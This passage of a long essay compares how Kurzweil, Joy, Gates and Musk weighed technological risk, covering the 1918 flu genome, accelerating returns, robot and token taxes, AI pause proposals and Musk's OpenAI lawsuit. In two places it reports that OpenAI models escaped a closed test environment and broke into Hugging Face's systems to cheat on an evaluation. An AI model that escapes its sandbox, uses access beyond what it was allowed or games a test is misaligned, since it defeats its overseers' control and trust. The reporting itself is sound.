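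Kurzweil conceded part of this. He told the committee that the software industry was almost unregulated, while scientists developing medical defences must follow rules that slow them at every step and cannot test those defences by exposing people to a weapon. Bioterrorists do not need the drug regulator's approval. He therefore said "we cannot have the same confidence" about biotechnology as about software. He wanted faster approval and much more money for general antiviral drugs.

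The Covid-19 pandemic lends some support to both men's arguments. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and by December people outside the trials were receiving vaccines designed from it. No earlier vaccine had been developed nearly as fast, and open publication made that speed possible. Yet the World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021 beyond the number expected in normal years, so even a vaccine developed within a year came too late for millions of people.

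### The 1918 influenza genome

In October 2005 Kurzweil and Joy took the same side. Scientists had reconstructed the influenza virus that killed about 50 million people in the pandemic that began in 1918, and the US health department had put its full genome in GenBank, a public database. In *A recipe for destruction*, a *New York Times* article, Kurzweil and Joy (2005) called publishing the genome "extremely foolish". They thought it more dangerous than publishing the design of an atomic bomb, because building a virus requires no plutonium and a virus could kill tens of millions of people or more, while one bomb might kill a million in a city.

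They proposed that scientists publish particular findings, such as a mutation that might explain why the virus was so deadly, and share the complete genome only with researchers who gave assurances about security. They did not object to the research itself. Joy had suggested a similar idea to Salon in 2000, a patent that the authorities would keep secret, though he doubted whether anyone could enforce it.

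The journal *Science* had required the researchers to deposit the genome as a condition of publication. A federal advisory board on biosecurity had reviewed the work and judged that the benefits outweighed the risks. Supporters of publication hoped that scientists everywhere would use the sequence to detect and resist new pandemics. Kurzweil himself makes this argument about computer viruses, saying that wide access to knowledge helps defenders most.

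Kurzweil can reply that a complete genome is closer to a weapon than to general knowledge, and that defenders are slower in biology than in computing. But then the lesson of computer viruses does not apply to the technology he considered the most urgent danger. If publishing the genome was the mistake, Joy's position also becomes much less demanding, because scientists may do dangerous research as long as they control the results, instead of giving it up.

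Kurzweil's forecasts strengthen the case for secrecy. He and Joy said that building the virus from scratch would be difficult but far from impossible. If the cost halved every year, a million-dollar job would cost less than a thousand dollars ten years later, and the genome would still be in the database. Published data that is fairly safe at first can become dangerous without anyone doing anything further.

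Publishing dangerous research is hard to reverse. KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be 'un-published'* (2005) quotes Kurzweil asking for immediate steps to remove the data. In their article, he and Joy admitted that this was a bit like trying to get the horses back into the barn. They asked instead for international agreements on future publications and for "a new Manhattan Project" to develop defences against viruses.

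Joy put some of his own effort into defence. Huang's *How much do we need to know?* (2006) reports that Joy's venture-capital firm announced a $200 million initiative that year for companies working against pandemics and biological attack. He still thought defence insufficient. In his 2006 talk *What I'm worried about, what I'm excited about*, he said society would ultimately have to limit individuals' access to "pandemic power". He also accepted that no limit would stop every determined person, so society would need sensible defences too. By then he and Kurzweil wanted much the same measures and differed mainly in how much they trusted those measures.

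### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's views on risk depend on how fast he thinks technology improves. He claims that it improves exponentially because people use each generation of tools to make the next, which he calls the law of accelerating returns. For example, engineers design new computers on existing ones, so better computers help them make the next improvement sooner.

If a quantity doubles every T years, then after t years it has grown by a factor of

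2^(t/T)

A quantity that doubles every year grows by a factor of 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, in forty years. Someone who expected it to gain the same amount every year as in the first would predict growth by a factor of only 41.

Kurzweil used this difference to defend Joy. In *How We Can Manage Our Way Through the Intertwined Promise and Peril* (2006), he described a Nobel Prize-winning biologist who thought self-replicating technology was a hundred years away, because researchers had solved about 1 per cent of the problem in the past year. Kurzweil agreed about the 1 per cent. But he believed the overall rate of progress doubles every ten years, so a hundred years of work at the present rate would take only about thirty.

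The same assumption produces his best-known figure. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil predicted about 20,000 years of progress in the twenty-first century, measured at the rate of the year 2000. If the first decade runs at twice that rate, the second at four times and the tenth at 1,024 times, the total is 20,460 years. If the rate rises smoothly instead of jumping at the start of each decade, the total is nearer 15,000. The difference hardly matters to his argument. Nobody can check either figure, because there is no unit for measuring a "year of progress".

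The evidence for computing is much better because people can measure a machine's price and speed. Kurzweil plotted 49 computers, starting with the punched-card equipment used for the 1890 American census. Computing power for a given price kept growing exponentially as engineers moved from mechanical devices to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expects this to continue because companies have a strong reason to invest in a new technology when the current one approaches its limits.

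A small change in the doubling time, T, makes a very large difference to the result, and Kurzweil has given different figures for it. In the same lecture, he counted 24 doublings in the roughly forty years since he arrived at MIT as a student, or one every twenty months, and said the pace had since quickened to one a year. In a June 2024 interview with the *Guardian*, however, he gave fifteen months. Over forty years, doubling every fifteen months produces growth by a factor of about 4 billion, less than a two-hundredth of the growth from yearly doubling.

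### The dates 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil expects AI to reach human level in 2029 and the singularity to come in 2045. He first gave the 2029 date in 1999, and in 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass as human in a demanding written conversation by then. In his July 2005 lecture, two months before the book that made 2045 famous, he dated the singularity to 2042.

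The dates are based on an estimate of how much computing the brain does. The Futurist article gives 10^16 calculations per second for one brain and 10^26 for all human brains together, a difference of ten billion times, or about 33 doublings. Even large errors in the estimate have a fairly small effect on the dates. Moravec's figure for one brain was 10^14, a hundred times lower, but if computing power doubles every year, this moves the date by less than seven years.

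Kurzweil kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He told the *Guardian* that AI would match the most skilled people in most respects by 2029, but might need a few more years to surpass them at a few things, such as writing Oscar-winning screenplays. He called the estimate conservative and said that Musk expected AGI sooner. When he accepted an alumni award at MIT in October 2025, he repeated that people do not appreciate that progress is accelerating, and forecast "incredible breakthroughs" over the next two decades.

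Kurzweil's predicted date for human-level AI has held up well. When he first published it, many experts thought such machines were at least a century away. By 2026, staff at the leading AI companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. Kurzweil deserves credit for making the prediction early, when he was nearly alone.

Kurzweil's other predicted dates have been less accurate. In 2006 he told readers of The Futurist that the most important breakthroughs in nanotechnology would come around 2025, and human-level AI a few years later. That year has passed without machines that can build almost any product from molecules. He also expected the genetic revolution to have its full effects by 2020, including much longer lives.

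The record often quoted in Kurzweil's favour should also be treated with caution. Search Engine Journal reports that only three of his 147 predictions about 2009 were wrong, but that count comes from his own 2010 review, in which he rated another 17 as partly correct. An independent marker might have been stricter about those.

### Objections to the extrapolation

Bess, in *Appendix L*, objects that exponential growth cannot continue in practice and that Kurzweil's reasoning soon becomes absurd. Kurzweil had written that the twentieth century achieved about twenty years of progress at the rate of 2000, that people would match it in the next fourteen years, and then again in seven. If each period were half as long as the one before, the periods would total 28 years, and progress would have to become infinite in 2028. Under Kurzweil's actual rule, a doubling every decade, the periods shrink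 by less than half each time and their sum has no limit, so progress never becomes infinite.

Bess's general point still holds after this correction. Kurzweil himself accepts that growth must stop at the limits of matter and energy, and claims only that those limits are far away. He has a century of measurements and several changes of technology to support his case for computers, but nothing comparable for medicine or manufacturing.

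In 2011 the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that faster computers do not produce intelligence unless people also know how to program them. They thought researchers would have to understand the brain to learn how, and that this understanding gets harder as they go deeper, a difficulty they called the complexity brake. Kurzweil replied that the brain's design must be fairly simple, because the genome that specifies it holds little information.

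Both sides expected the study of the brain to matter more than it has. In his 2003 testimony, Kurzweil predicted that scientists would copy the software of human intelligence by reverse engineering the brain. Instead, companies trained language models on huge amounts of text, with computing power that earlier researchers could not have afforded. Allen and Greaves were wrong about the obstacle, at least for AI. Their argument still applies to medicine, where researchers do have to understand the body. It may explain why the dates Kurzweil predicted for medical advances have slipped while his date for AI has not.

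Kurzweil also extends his curve back through the history of life, from the first cells to the printing press, with less and less time between major events. When critics complained that he had picked events to fit the curve, he used fourteen lists from other sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and got a similar result. But everyone who makes such a list knows more about recent events than about ancient ones, so the lists may share a bias towards recent events. The New York Review of Books objects that Darwin's theory gives evolution no goal, and so cannot support a story of steady progress towards higher intelligence. Kurzweil's forecasts for the next twenty years do not depend on that story, because they can rest on the measurements of computers alone.

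Reviewers of Kurzweil's 2024 book noticed missing steps between today's technology and his forecast. The Diplomatic Courier's *AI Futurist Runs Amok* criticizes him for moving from Musk's brain implants straight to tiny robots in the brain, with nothing in between. An exponential curve of how much computing people will be able to buy doesn't show how to get a robot safely into a brain or run the clinical trials.

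### Why Kurzweil did not sign the 2023 letter

Kurzweil applied the idea of granularity to AI when a Future of Life Institute letter called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In a short statement, he explained why he had not signed. He thought "more powerful than GPT-4" was too vague a criterion to be practical, and that companies and countries that agreed to pause might fall far behind those that refused. He also expected AI to bring great benefits in medicine, education and renewable energy, so he wanted to address the signers' safety concerns in a more tailored way.

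Kurzweil did not dismiss those concerns. He mentioned that he had helped draw up the Asilomar AI Principles, a set of guidelines from a 2017 conference, and Search Engine Journal also notes his role. His complaint about vagueness was fair, because the letter gave no measure of power. His appeal to medicine is weaker against this proposal, because researchers could have gone on using GPT-4 and every smaller system during the six months. The proposed pause was much narrower than the broad relinquishment he had argued against in 2000. He also worked for Google, one of the companies that would have had to stop. He did not describe the tailored measures he preferred in his statement, so it is hard to judge whether they would have dealt with the danger.

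### Precaution and its opposite

Kurzweil had also taken part in an attempt to replace the precautionary principle, as a keynote participant in an online summit in 2004. The transhumanist philosopher Max More developed a rival rule from the summit in *The Proactionary Principle*, which argues that precaution "inherently biases" institutions towards the status quo. A regulator who blocks a useful drug causes harm as surely as one who approves a dangerous drug, but the people the useful drug would have helped never find out.

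More's rule starts from people's freedom to innovate. Under the short version in the archived encyclopedia entry *Proactionary principle*, anyone proposing a restriction should rely on science rather than popular fears and account for the harm the restriction would do, including lost opportunities. Restrictions should be in proportion to the size and probability of the harm they are meant to prevent. More reverses the strong precautionary principle by requiring people who want to stop an innovation to show that stopping it would do more good than harm.

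The two principles are clear to apply to ordinary products but not to Joy's fears. Econlib (2007) reproduces More's instructions for ranking threats, which put more certain threats before less certain ones and lasting harm before temporary harm. An engineered plague is both uncertain and irreversible, so these two criteria conflict. More recommends choosing the measure with the highest expected value, calculated by weighting each outcome by its probability.

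Suppose that openly publishing the influenza genome carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that killed 50 million people. The expected loss would be 50,000 lives, so under More's rule the scientists should have restricted the full sequence to approved researchers unless open access would save more than 50,000 additional lives. Kurzweil could therefore support both More's principle and the article he wrote with Joy. If the chance were 1 in a million, the expected loss would be 50 lives and publication would be much easier to defend. More wanted decisions to follow the available science, but no one has a record of such attacks to help judge which probability is more accurate.

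## Gates on manageable risks and the speed of adoption

Joy and Kurzweil argued about which research people should give up. Bill Gates has paid more attention to a later stage, when employers replace workers with machines. Since 2017 he has wanted governments to slow this by taxing robots. For years he opposed slowing the development of AI itself, partly because he believed people would manage its risks as they had managed those of cars and computers, a comparison he abandoned in 2026.

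### Gates's statements from 2015 to 2023

In January 2015 a Reddit user asked Gates how much of a threat superintelligence posed to human existence. He placed himself "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence", according to Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*. He expected machines to do many jobs before they became superintelligent, and thought this would be good if people managed it well. A few decades later, he expected, machines would be intelligent enough to worry about. He agreed with Musk and did not understand why some people were unconcerned. A week earlier, according to Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015), he had said that he was not trying to "stop things or slow things down". The two remarks are compatible, because someone can worry about a danger that seems decades away without wanting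 to slow today's work.

Gates set out his views at length in March 2023, in *The Age of AI has Begun*. In 2022, he had challenged OpenAI to train a model that could pass an advanced school biology exam. He expected this to take two or three years, but OpenAI did it in a few months, and the model got 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions right. Still, he wrote that the problem of AI running out of control was "no more urgent today" than before the recent advances, and that AGI might be a decade or a century away. The exam result had come much sooner than he predicted, which was a good reason to take the nearer date seriously.

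In April 2023 Bill Gates told Reuters that asking one group to pause would not solve the problems, and he doubted that every country would stop. In May he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American research group. It listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, but proposed no particular measure, so he could sign it without supporting a pause.

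Gates's July 2023 essay, *The risks of AI are real but manageable*, covers only risks that were already present or soon would be. He set aside AI that could learn any subject or task, and he did not argue that people could manage a superintelligence. He also opposed temporarily keeping people from using new developments in AI, arguing that criminals would not stop making new tools and that defenders had to keep up.

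### Slowing adoption without slowing development

Gates first explained the robot tax to Kevin Delaney, editor of the news site Quartz. In Delaney's transcript, *Bill Gates* (2017), Gates said governments should be willing to tax robots more and "even slow down the speed of that adoption somewhat". Governments could use the time to find out which communities suffered most and which retraining schemes worked. He wanted displaced workers to move into jobs such as caring for elderly people and teaching smaller classes. He preferred taxing automation to banning parts of it.

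A tax on warehouse robots does not stop laboratories from training better models, and warehouses could still buy existing robots during a pause in training. Pope Leo XIV, whose encyclical Gates has praised, also calls for slower adoption.

Slower adoption would give workers time to adjust but do little about misuse or loss of control. A terrorist group needs only one copy of a capable model. A model can also cause trouble before any customer has it, and a tax on employers would not prevent that. As Pringle (2026) reports in *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two of its models had hacked their way out of a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test.

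Gates proposes separate rules for these dangers. He told GeekWire that governments should require monitoring of any AI model that can design new molecules, because such a model could help someone engineer a disease. The rule would cover free models too, and would have to stop companies from copying a model elsewhere and removing the monitoring. The rule would be very hard to enforce once a model could be downloaded, because a criminal could run it unmonitored on a private computer. Governments might therefore have to ban the free release of such models.

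### What the tax would do to an employer's decision

In 2017 Gates said that if a robot replaced a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work a year and pays tax on that income, governments should tax the robot "at a similar level". He returned to the idea in a long essay in August 2026, which a news blog shortened and reprinted as *Guest essay*. He argued that the American tax system pushes firms towards machines, because employers pay payroll tax on a worker's earnings but can usually write off the cost of a robot straight away. The write-off matters less than Gates implies, because firms deduct wages too. Its main advantage is that firms can deduct the full cost of a machine in the first year, even though they will use it for many years.

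American employers pay 7.65 per cent of most wages in payroll tax. Suppose a machine can do the job of a worker paid $50,000 a year for $48,000 a year, including repairs and borrowing costs, and the government considers taxing the machine at $10,000 a year.

| Employer's yearly cost | Worker | Machine without the tax | Machine with the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage or running cost | $50,000 | $48,000 | $48,000 |
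| Tax on the worker or machine | $3,825 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Total | $53,825 | $48,000 | $58,000 |

Without the tax, the employer saves $5,825 a year by buying the machine. The tax makes the worker $4,175 cheaper than the machine, so the worker keeps the job.

The protection does not last if machines keep getting cheaper. Without the tax, the employer will switch once the machine costs less than $53,825 a year. With it, the machine's cost before tax has to fall below $43,825. The tax delays the switch by about two years if that cost falls by 10 per cent a year, but by only about seven months if it falls by 30 per cent a year. A fixed tax delays adoption less when the technology improves faster, so adoption is harder to slow if nobody slows development.

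Gates wrote that a robot tax would slow the rush away from human labour only "a little" and raise money for retraining and a stronger safety net. In his essay's example, a $10-an-hour robot replaces a $20-an-hour worker. A tax would have to more than double the robot's cost to save the job, but even a smaller tax would raise revenue after the worker had gone.

According to a 2017 Fortune article, computer automation was increasing employment in most industries, so a robot tax would slow job growth. Automation can increase employment when it lowers prices and customers buy so much more that firms need extra staff. Gates accepted in 2026 that cheaper software would create new demand for engineers, but only as long as people were still better at some of the work, such as design. If AI can do the additional work too, higher demand no longer protects jobs.

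Oren Etzioni, who had earlier criticised warnings like Hawking's, replied to Gates in GeekWire. He agreed that AI would displace workers, starting with the young, and pointed out that taxes on wages pay for the safety net those workers would need. But he thought most of Gates's remedies were wrong.

In 2026 Gates extended his proposed tax to tokens, the small units in which companies measure AI use. The *NY Times* post on TaxProf Blog reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, had proposed a bill for a token tax the same month. Gates wants the tax to spare purely beneficial uses, such as making medicine and education cheaper. That would be difficult because tax officials would have to know what each token was for, and a hospital may use the same model to advise patients and to replace its billing clerks.

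Gates would also keep machines out of some jobs, which he calls "Human Reserved". He told Axios, in *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026), that some jobs might be reserved for people forever, while others would be protected temporarily for workers who could not realistically change careers. He said society could reserve at most 40 per cent of jobs, according to The Next Web's *Bill Gates proposes ‘Human Reserved’ jobs and a tax on AI tokens*. He has not worked out who would choose the jobs or how to stop companies from cheating. The proposal goes further than his 2017 position, when he said a tax was better than a ban.

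### The argument from earlier technologies

In July 2023 Gates wrote that the best reason to think people could manage AI's risks was that "we have done it before". After the first car crashes, he noted, people did not ban cars but introduced speed limits, safety standards, driving licences and laws against drunk driving. He argued that personal computers and the internet had also caused turbulence but left people better off. His argument depends on AI's risks being similar enough to those of earlier technologies for people to correct their mistakes as they go along.

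Cars suit this approach because a single crash kills few people, investigators can find out what went wrong, and manufacturers can make the next car safer. But many people can still die while a risk is managed this way. More than a million Americans had died on the roads before the United States passed its first national car-safety law in 1966.

Some of the AI risks in the essay resemble car crashes. Gates compared deepfakes, which are fake audio and video of real people, with email scams that most users eventually learned to recognise. A deepfake can ruin someone or disrupt an election, but people can learn from it and become harder to fool. Cyberattacks fit this comparison less well. Programmers can repair software, as Kurzweil stressed when he wrote about computer viruses, but Gates reported in 2026 that attackers were gaining new abilities faster than defenders could fix weaknesses.

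AI's effect on jobs differs from that of earlier changes mainly in its speed. Gates noted in 2026 that America's move from farming to office work took several generations. He thinks AI could transform law, medicine, software and manufacturing within about a decade, according to RCPmag (2026). If the people in an occupation are spread evenly over a forty-year career, one in forty retires each year. The occupation can then shrink by a quarter in ten years without anyone losing a job, although it will have no openings for young people. If it shrinks by half in that time, many people will lose their jobs in mid-career. Even if governments later correct a badly designed benefit or retraining scheme, a 55-year-old who has lost a job will not have another thirty years to build a new career.

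Engineered diseases do not fit the comparison with cars. In his January 2026 letter, which Pringle (2026) quotes, Gates wrote that a non-government group using open source AI to design a biological weapon was "an even greater risk" than a natural pandemic. Joy's warning applies here, because nobody could recall the virus after the first attack. Hawking made a similar point about loss of control when he wrote that people may get only one chance with strong AI.

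In 2023 Gates used arms control as a precedent for handling an AI arms race. He credited the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons with preventing all-out nuclear war, and suggested that governments consider an agency for AI like the one that inspects nuclear sites. Its inspectors monitor uranium and reactors to stop countries from building bombs, rather than waiting for an accident and then writing better rules. This precedent therefore supports controls on dangerous development, which are much stricter than the road rules Gates used as his main example.

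The historical record is also biased towards success, because nobody would be left to write about a technology that had killed everyone.

### What changed in 2026

Gates now rejects the comparison he had considered his best reason. In 2023 he expected AI to affect work as much as the personal computer had, though less dramatically than the Industrial Revolution. In August 2026 he called analogies with past innovations "misleading", because no earlier technology could spread so quickly or think and move like a human. In *My open letter to Congress about AI*, addressed to the Congress that begins in January 2027, he calls the analogy with personal computers and the internet "totally misleading".

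He explained the change in a *New York Times* interview, which appears in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026). He said progress had far surpassed his expectations, and he was shocked that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, was in a meaningful sense better at programming than he was. He also complained that the industry was ignoring warning signs it had once promised to heed. He told GeekWire that these included AI that makes biological weapons easier to build and AI that escapes human control. He had thought loss of control was many years away but was no longer sure.

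Gates also changed his view on slowing development. Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026) reports that he wrote in August that he would probably support a "credible plan" to slow AI advances globally, but did not expect one. A plan that bound every country would largely address his 2023 objection that other people would not stop.

Several AI executives called for a coordinated slowdown that September. According to Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, the most detailed plan came from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who admitted that getting China to cooperate would be difficult. Gates had given geopolitics as one of his own reasons for doubt. *Bill Gates says Trump's AI views point to societal blind spot* reports that after President Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown, Gates told CBS News that most of society was "still not aware of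 how quickly it's moving". The remark explains why he thought politicians were slow to act but does not endorse Amodei's plan.

Gates's financial ties do not explain his support for the tax. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI by 2023 (Fortune, 2023), and a token tax would raise costs for Microsoft's customers. Gates left the company's board in 2020, but his fortune came from it. His foundation has more to gain from the exemption he proposes for medicine and education. It devoted its *Goalkeepers 2026 Report* to AI and inequality, and GeekWire reports that it also wants AI to work as well in African languages as in English. Gates expects AI to do more good than harm in the poorest countries, where doctors and teachers are scarce. The exemption is easiest to defend there, because using AI in a clinic with no doctor does not put a doctor out of work.

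## Musk on building the technology he warns about

Elon Musk founded an AI laboratory in 2023, nine years after he first warned that AI could destroy humanity. He says that other people will build the technology whatever he does, and that he would rather take part than watch. His critics suspect he uses the warnings to hold back competitors.

### From the "demon" to OpenAI

In October 2014, Musk told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that AI was probably the greatest threat to human existence. He said its developers were "summoning the demon", like people in stories who feel sure they can control it, and suggested that governments should oversee the work. He had invested in the British AI company DeepMind before Google bought it that January, and said he did so to keep an eye on the field rather than to make a profit.

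In January 2015 Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI beneficial. That December he founded OpenAI, a nonprofit laboratory, with Sam Altman and others. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk and Altman had spent weeks discussing their fear that profit-seeking companies, especially Google, would control AI. Unlike the research he had funded in January, OpenAI's work included building more capable systems, so Musk was now funding a competitor in the race that worried him.

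In July 2017, Musk told US state governors that AI was a rare case in which governments should regulate before something went wrong. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, was asked about Musk in a live broadcast a week later. He called doomsday talk "pretty irresponsible" and said that people who argue against AI are arguing against safer cars and better diagnosis of disease. Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of AI was "limited". Neither man dealt with the other's point. Musk had asked for oversight, which need not have delayed medical AI by much, and benefits such as safer cars would not make up for the danger if he was right about it.

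By then OpenAI's founders had realised that a nonprofit could not raise enough money to build advanced AI and were discussing a for-profit company. Roytburg reports that Musk wanted to be its chief executive and have majority control, but lost a power struggle with Altman. Musk left in February 2018, citing a conflict with Tesla's own AI work (Legum, 2026, *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*). OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary the following year.

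### A pause letter and a new company

In March 2023 Musk signed the pause letter that Kurzweil declined to sign. He had registered an AI company, xAI, in Nevada about two weeks earlier. When he launched it publicly in July, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic.

Musk kept warning politicians. In September 2023 he told US senators in a closed meeting that he worried about data centres big enough to be seen from space. He also said he had raised the risks of superintelligence with senior Chinese officials, according to a person in the room quoted by Fortune (2023). Two months later, appearing with the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, at a summit on AI safety, he said regulation would be annoying but "having a referee is a good thing", according to Fortune's *Elon Musk says AI regulation ‘will be annoying’* (2023). After the summit, GZERO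 Media's *OK, Doomer* (2023) commented that Musk "has long played it both ways".

In August 2024 Musk said that California should probably pass SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety precautions for AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it in September. The same year, Musk's staff built Colossus, a giant AI data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days.

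In March 2024 Musk put the chance that AI would end humanity at about 10 or 20 per cent, and said the likely benefits outweighed the risk. With about 8 billion people alive, a 10 per cent chance of losing everyone is an expected loss of 800 million lives. Anyone who believes that figure has a strong reason to make sacrifices for even a small reduction in the risk. That reason could justify building a safer AI, if doing so reduces the danger, but it wouldn't justify building an ordinary one slightly sooner.

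At the launch of xAI's Grok 4 model in July 2025, Musk said AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that even if it were not, he would at least like to be alive to see it happen. In January 2026 he repeated that he would slow AI down if he could. The two remarks are consistent if he believes he cannot stop AI's development and has accepted that. But his curiosity is a reason only for him, and other people would share the bad outcome without having chosen it.

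### The lawsuit against OpenAI

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying its charitable mission. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026, and Musk testified for three days. On the first day he told the jury that AI "could kill us all", and said he wanted a future like *Star Trek* rather than *The Terminator*.

*Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Musk said he had long had "extreme concerns" about AI and expected it to be smarter than any human as soon as 2027. He testified that Google had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent" in 2015, and that he had wanted a "counterpoint" to it. He said he could have founded OpenAI as a for-profit company but chose a nonprofit for the public good.

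The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, did not want the jury to decide how dangerous AI is. She barred Stuart Russell, an expert witness called by Musk's lawyers, from giving his opinion on the likelihood of extinction, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* that she also pointed out to Musk's lawyers that their client, "despite these risks", was building a company in "the exact same space". She added that many people did not want to put humanity's future in his hands.

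Witnesses from OpenAI said Musk wanted control. Brockman recalled Musk saying that people needed to know he was in charge. Altman testified that the founders started OpenAI partly because they did not think any one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are", according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Both men were defendants with a lot to lose, and Brockman's stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. But Musk's wish for majority control in 2017 fits their account, because he would not have needed to own most of the company just to have a say in the AI race.

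On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed his claims. The Decoder reports, citing the verdict form, that the jurors answered only the questions about timing, so the court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk said he would appeal, but he may find it hard to win. When he knew enough to sue is a question of fact, and the judge said in court that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding, according to DW.

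### Review by rival laboratories

Musk made his most specific safety proposal two months after the verdict, in an interview with Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of *The Economist*. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the plan. The leading companies would hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security. Each would also give its rivals a week or two of access to a new model before releasing it, so that "competitors can keep each other honest". The government would step in only if a company flagged a security problem that the developer was not working to fix. Musk wanted the system to start immediately because he considered six months a long time at the present rate of progress. He was prepared to put aside his quarrel with Altman to make it work.

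His position had changed considerably since 2023, when he called for a referee. He now argued that officials who lack deep technical knowledge and are not building the most advanced systems themselves would struggle to judge whether a model is fit for release. However, governments can hire people with that knowledge. Sunak's government set up an institute for this purpose at the time of the 2023 summit. It recruited researchers from leading laboratories and has tested models before their release.

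Rivals make qualified, tough inspectors because they know where models tend to fail and they gain if a competitor has to fix something. But the same motive could lead a reviewer to exaggerate a fault to delay a launch. Alternatively, companies that expect to review each other repeatedly might agree to be lenient. Musk's plan relies on a company to alert the government, so the government wouldn't learn of a problem if they all kept quiet.

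The plan would have gone further than existing cooperation. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but they do not show one another unreleased models. xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was not a member.

A more serious weakness is that a review shortly before release would not prevent accidents inside the developer's laboratory. Just after Musk recorded the interview, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. Two weeks is also a short time to find a fault that appears only in rare conditions.

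A company can offer its own models for review without waiting for anyone else to agree. Musk had an early opportunity to do so on 12 August, twenty days after the interview appeared, when his company released its new flagship model, Grok 4.6 (SiliconANGLE, *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities*, 2026).

### "Dario is right"

Anthropic's Dario Amodei published his plan for a slowdown in an essay on 12 September 2026. Days earlier, an Anthropic employee had resigned, saying the industry's leaders were "gambling with our lives", according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026). About an hour after the essay appeared, Musk quoted it on X, the social network he owns, and added "Dario is right". Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it later the same day.

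Berkowitz (2026) notes in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. He had signed the 2023 letter, but he had no model on the market then. This time he agreed to a slowdown that would apply to a working business. But his three words did not commit him to any particular limit, and The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) noted that it was unclear how far any of the companies would go.

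That November, Musk's company SpaceX announced plans to spend $74 billion on data centres in Arizona and Texas, according to *马斯克承认AI研发落后对手* (2026), a summary of a *New York Times* investigation by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The AI division had a new name, SpaceXSI, in which "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence". Its Grok Bot reached 800,000 paid weekly users, although Musk, quoted in Osmonbekov's *Grok Bot is growing fast* (2026), called its costs "unsustainably high" compared with its revenue.

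The company did cut back in places, apparently for commercial reasons. It laid off about 60 people who worked on Grok's image and video generator, The Information reports in *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. It also rented more of its computers to competitors. Musk had told staff that the company was behind Anthropic and OpenAI, and that it would earn more by renting out computing power than by using all of it for Grok. In August he had briefly renamed a group chat of several hundred engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete".

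Anthropic became one of the biggest customers. In November it disclosed agreements with Musk's company worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, and it expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once it had received all the capacity. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October to use about 110,000 Nvidia chips. Musk was thus slowing his own laboratory relative to its rivals while giving two of the leading developers more computing power for training. In December OpenAI agreed to keep supplying its models to SpaceX's coding tool, reversing an earlier plan to end the contract, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026).

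### The case for joining the race

Musk has never set out his reasoning formally, but his statements since 2023 amount to this argument:

1. Other people will build very powerful AI whether or not he does.
2. Someone who stays out of the industry has no influence over how they build it.
3. An AI that seeks the truth above all else would be safer than the ones his rivals are making.
4. He should therefore build a truth-seeking AI.

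The conclusion needs one more premise, which Musk seldom discusses: that his entry does not make everyone else's AI more dangerous.

By 2023 the first premise was true in the sense that Musk could not have stopped AI by staying out. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were all training large models, as were several Chinese companies. But the premise is not about speed. If a new competitor brings superintelligence forward by a year, people have a year less to learn how to control it, even if it would have come eventually anyway.

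The heads of other laboratories can reason the same way. Suppose five of them would all prefer to slow down together, but each keeps going because the other four will not stop. Each is right about the others, and all five get a result none wanted. The four endorsements of September 2026 suggest that the leading American companies may be in roughly this position. The premise that others will not stop is therefore a good reason not to stop alone, but it gives little reason to think an agreement is impossible.

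### Influence from outside the industry

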